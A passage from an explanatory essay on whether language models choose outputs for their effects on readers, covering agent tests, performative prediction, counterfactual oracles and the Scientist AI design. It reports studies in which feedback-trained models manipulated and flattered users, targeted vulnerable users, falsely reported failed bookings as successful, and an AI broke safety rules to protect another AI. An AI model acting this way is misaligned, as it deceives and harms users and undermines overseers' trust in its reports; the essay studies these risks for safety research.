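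*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) gives a reason why habits should eventually fail. Information gain depends on an agent's current beliefs, which change as it learns, so there is no fixed mapping from observations to expected free energy. This is convincing if "observations" means only the latest message. But a language model's input is the whole conversation, which determines what an ideal reasoner should believe, given fixed starting beliefs. A fixed network could therefore, in principle, approximate the mapping from conversations to expected free energy.

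### Predictors that ignore their own effects

A commenter on the forum post that preceded the paper by Kulveit and colleagues distinguished embedded predictors from consequence-blind ones. An embedded predictor learns from data that include its own output and the effects of that output, so it can reduce its errors by making the world easier to predict. A predictor trained on text that already exists is consequence-blind, because its output can't change that text.

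Suppose that in the training text, "the bridge is" continues with "open" 60 percent of the time and "closed" 40 percent. The rest of the passage costs 2 nats of prediction error if the bridge is open and 5 if it is closed, since reports of closed bridges go into reasons and detours. One model gives the two words their true frequencies, while another gives "open" 99 percent. Their average errors over the whole passage are:

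| Text used for scoring | 60 percent "open" | 99 percent "open" |
|---|---|---|
| existing text | 3.87 | 5.05 |
| text the model generates | 3.87 | 2.09 |

Favouring "open" makes a model worse at predicting existing text, because the passages about closed bridges are still there. The second model predicts its own text better by rarely raising the difficult subject. Training on existing text therefore doesn't reward a model for steering the conversation towards easy continuations or for getting a traveller across.

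A consequence-blind model can still think ahead. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that predicting a chess move requires working out how the opponent might respond. Language models also prepare for later words. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is almost certainly "is". Training rewards this preparation because it improves predictions of later words in the same fixed text.

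The training goal also doesn't determine what the trained model does. A consequence-blind model can imitate people who choose their words for effect, so its continuation of a salesman's speech will be persuasive. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives may explain some misbehaviour that doesn't serve the user's goal, such as breaking safety rules to protect another AI. In such cases, the people whose writing the model learned from, rather than the model itself, chose what to say for its effects.

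Newer training methods have made pure consequence-blindness rarer. Some training text now comes from earlier models, so it is no longer independent of how models behave. Another commenter noted that OpenAI's o1 learned to reason by reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for outcomes. The reasoning o1 writes before its final answer affects whether that answer earns a reward. Training therefore selects words for their effects, but these are effects on the model's own later text. A model trained that way on maths problems needn't have learned anything about influencing readers.

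*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* describes a small environment for testing whether a system takes the effects of its actions into account. The system repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves, where cooperating reduces its reward now but increases its reward at the next step. A system that ignores the effects of its actions would not be expected to cooperate. However, a language model could also cooperate because it imitates people who cooperate in such games, so a positive result would need further checks.

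### Would it have answered differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Choosing right gives it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter instead usually puts the cheese on the left, the mouse learns over many trials to choose left. A second check tests whether the mouse switched in order to get the cheese. If its choices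 no longer affect where it ends up, moving the cheese should no longer change its choices.

The partition depends on which variables appear in f_a and f_η, the rules for the active and external states. The causal test is whether f_a itself would have been different if f_η had been different. A thermometer's pointer is an active state but fails this test, because the metal strip would move it in the same way even if everyone who read the dial began to dress for the wrong weather.

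For the bridge example, the test needs a traveller who reacts differently, such as one who always does the opposite of what the model suggests. The model can't adapt to this unless the conversation mentions it. If the conversation does, and the bridge is open, the model might write "the bridge is closed" to get the traveller across. For the second check, the experimenter would add that nobody will read the answer. If the model then went back to "open", it would have adapted its earlier answer to the reader's reaction.

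Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent after training, because it is frozen and can't adapt. They say the training process is an agent, because training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. Language models complicate this, because a model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour in response to a description of new circumstances in its context window.

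A model could also fail the bridge test because it is honest. It might predict exactly what the contrary traveller will do and still write "open". Similarly, a witness in court should give the same testimony regardless of what the jury will conclude from it, and testifying is clearly an action. So it would be too strict to require that every answer be chosen for its effect on what the listener does next. But the witness would speak louder if the jury couldn't hear, so some effects, such as being understood, do guide what the witness does. It would be more reasonable to require only that answers be sensitive to effects of that kind.

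The result also depends on how much of a system's history counts as part of it. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat won't adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that. The thermostat therefore passes the test if the system includes the process that created it. By the same reasoning, a model trained on fixed text passes if the system includes developers who would have changed its training had travellers reacted badly. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of variables affects what their method identifies as a decision, much as the choice of boundary affects which states are active.

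### Training on approval

A change in how readers react can't alter a model trained only on fixed text if the developers keep the text and the training method the same. Training on users' approval makes the model depend on their reactions. For example, training makes confident answers more likely if users reward them, and would make cautious answers more likely if users started to reward those instead.

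Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what such training can produce. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other models. The simulated users gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process with the new version. The conversations began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings:

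- In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and liked being encouraged.
- In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did it, they had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation.
- In the booking setting, the model had a tool for buying tickets. The tool failed, but the user couldn't see this.
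- In the political setting, users liked answers that agreed with them.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings. The model encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views and falsely reported that bookings had succeeded. In the advice setting, it learned to leave out the negative consequences of an action the user was considering, which made the user much more likely to take it. This setting is closest to the bridge because training rewarded answers partly for what the user did after reading them.

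Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged only them, while behaving appropriately with the others. This is close to the kind of intervention Kenton and colleagues describe, because the two groups reacted differently to the same advice and the model learned to answer them differently. The vulnerable users were probably easier to recognise than they would be in real conversations, because the researchers had prompted another model to write signs of gullibility or dependence into their backgrounds.

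The experiment is stronger evidence that training selected answers for their effects than that the trained model chose them for their effects during a conversation. After training, the model might have encouraged users who showed signs of gullibility without predicting how they would react. When the researchers let the model write hidden reasoning, some of it was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but in most of it the model justified whatever training had rewarded, which fits a learned habit at least as well as a plan.

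The simulated feedback wasn't meant to represent typical users, and Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. But a related problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it was too flattering. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes together had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery.

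Developers can't remove the incentive just by replacing live users with a model of them. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal for recommendation systems in which the reward depends on predicted clicks instead of actual ones. If people reacted differently to recommendations, a predictor that learned from past clicks would make different predictions, and the system would recommend different things. Similarly, developers often train language models with a reward model that predicts human ratings. Training still selects answers for their effect on people, but it does so using a record of how people reacted before.

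It also matters which effect the training selects for. Raters usually record only what they like, so training can select "the bridge is open" because it sounds clear and polite rather than because it helps anyone cross.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In performative prediction, a forecast can affect its own accuracy even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a model publishes the probability q that the bridge will be jammed at five o'clock, and the actual probability is 0.9 − 0.8q because people who read a high forecast stay away. If the model publishes 0.9, the probability of a jam falls to 0.18. The forecast is accurate only at q = 0.5.

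Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a consistent forecast as:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Q is the predictor's estimate of event y given context x, and Q̃ is the forecast the system releases. The condition requires the forecast to match the predictor's estimate of what will happen once people have read it. The "do" marks the release as an intervention, as in the example of the prize and the frog.

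Several forecasts may meet this condition, or none. Suppose the keeper opens the bridge in the evening only if enough people turn up. If the published probability of opening is below 0.5, few people come and the bridge opens with probability 0.1. Otherwise many come, and it opens with probability 0.8. A model could publish either 0.1 or 0.8 and be right. If training scores its forecasts by squared error after people have read them, the average error is 0.09 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Training would reward the model for keeping the bridge closed, because a closed bridge is easier to predict. A model trained only on old records might publish the same forecast and have the same effect, but training would not have selected the forecast for that effect.

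### Removing the incentive

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, later proposed a counterfactual oracle to remove this reward. A random process occasionally erases an answer before anyone sees it. Only the erased answers are scored, by comparing them with what happened. Influencing readers therefore can't improve the oracle's score, because nobody reads the answers that are scored.

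The design works well for facts that don't depend on the answer, such as whether engineers have closed the bridge for repairs. It works less well for the traffic jam. If nobody reads a forecast, the bridge is jammed with probability 0.9, so a perfectly trained oracle answers 0.9. That answer is correct only if nobody reads it, because the probability drops to 0.18 when people do.

The Predictor described earlier is part of a design called Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 and developed further in 2026. It learns from a fixed set of records that distinguish established facts from claims. For example, "the bridge is open" might be recorded as "a traveller wrote on Monday that the bridge is open". The Predictor therefore learns to explain why people said things, including things they said to get what they wanted, rather than to imitate them.

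Training may include questions about what would happen if the system released a particular answer, but no training signal flows back through that answer. If engineers later record what happened, they can add the record to the data for a later Predictor as ordinary evidence. In this design, an answer's effects can return to the system even though training did not select the answer for those effects.

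Bengio and colleagues also state the aim as a symmetry. If two futures are equally likely before the system acts and differ only in how chance events turn out, training shouldn't favour a Predictor for bringing about one rather than the other. In their example, a point moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts influence each step. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the point towards five steps to the right, because it would have to pull equally towards five steps to the left. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry doesn't stop it from steering the point towards the middle.

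They also prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small, but the bound is useful only if they are small in a real system. They have set requirements for preparing the records but have not yet given a finished method.

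The complete system does choose some answers for their effects. A guardrail, which uses the Predictor to estimate harm, withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit. Suppose an answer about the bridge would raise the probability of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. That would raise the log-odds by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a limit of 2 would withhold the answer. When several forecasts would be self-consistent, the surrounding code chooses among them by written criteria. *AI Safety* describes how the Predictor could also forecast the consequences of actions an agent proposes, such as installing a software patch. The selection then happens outside the Predictor, which only supplies estimates.

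The answer is still an active state in both designs, even though they remove the reward for influencing readers. They change how training selects answers, but not which states can influence the text or be influenced by it. Bengio and colleagues treat releasing a prediction as an action that can affect the future. In Scientist AI, the active state is the raw estimate if the boundary encloses only the Predictor, and the released answer if it encloses the whole system. An answer erased by the counterfactual oracle's random process is like one the traveller never read, since the same channel reaches readers on other days. The output would be like text sent to a disconnected port only if the process erased every answer.
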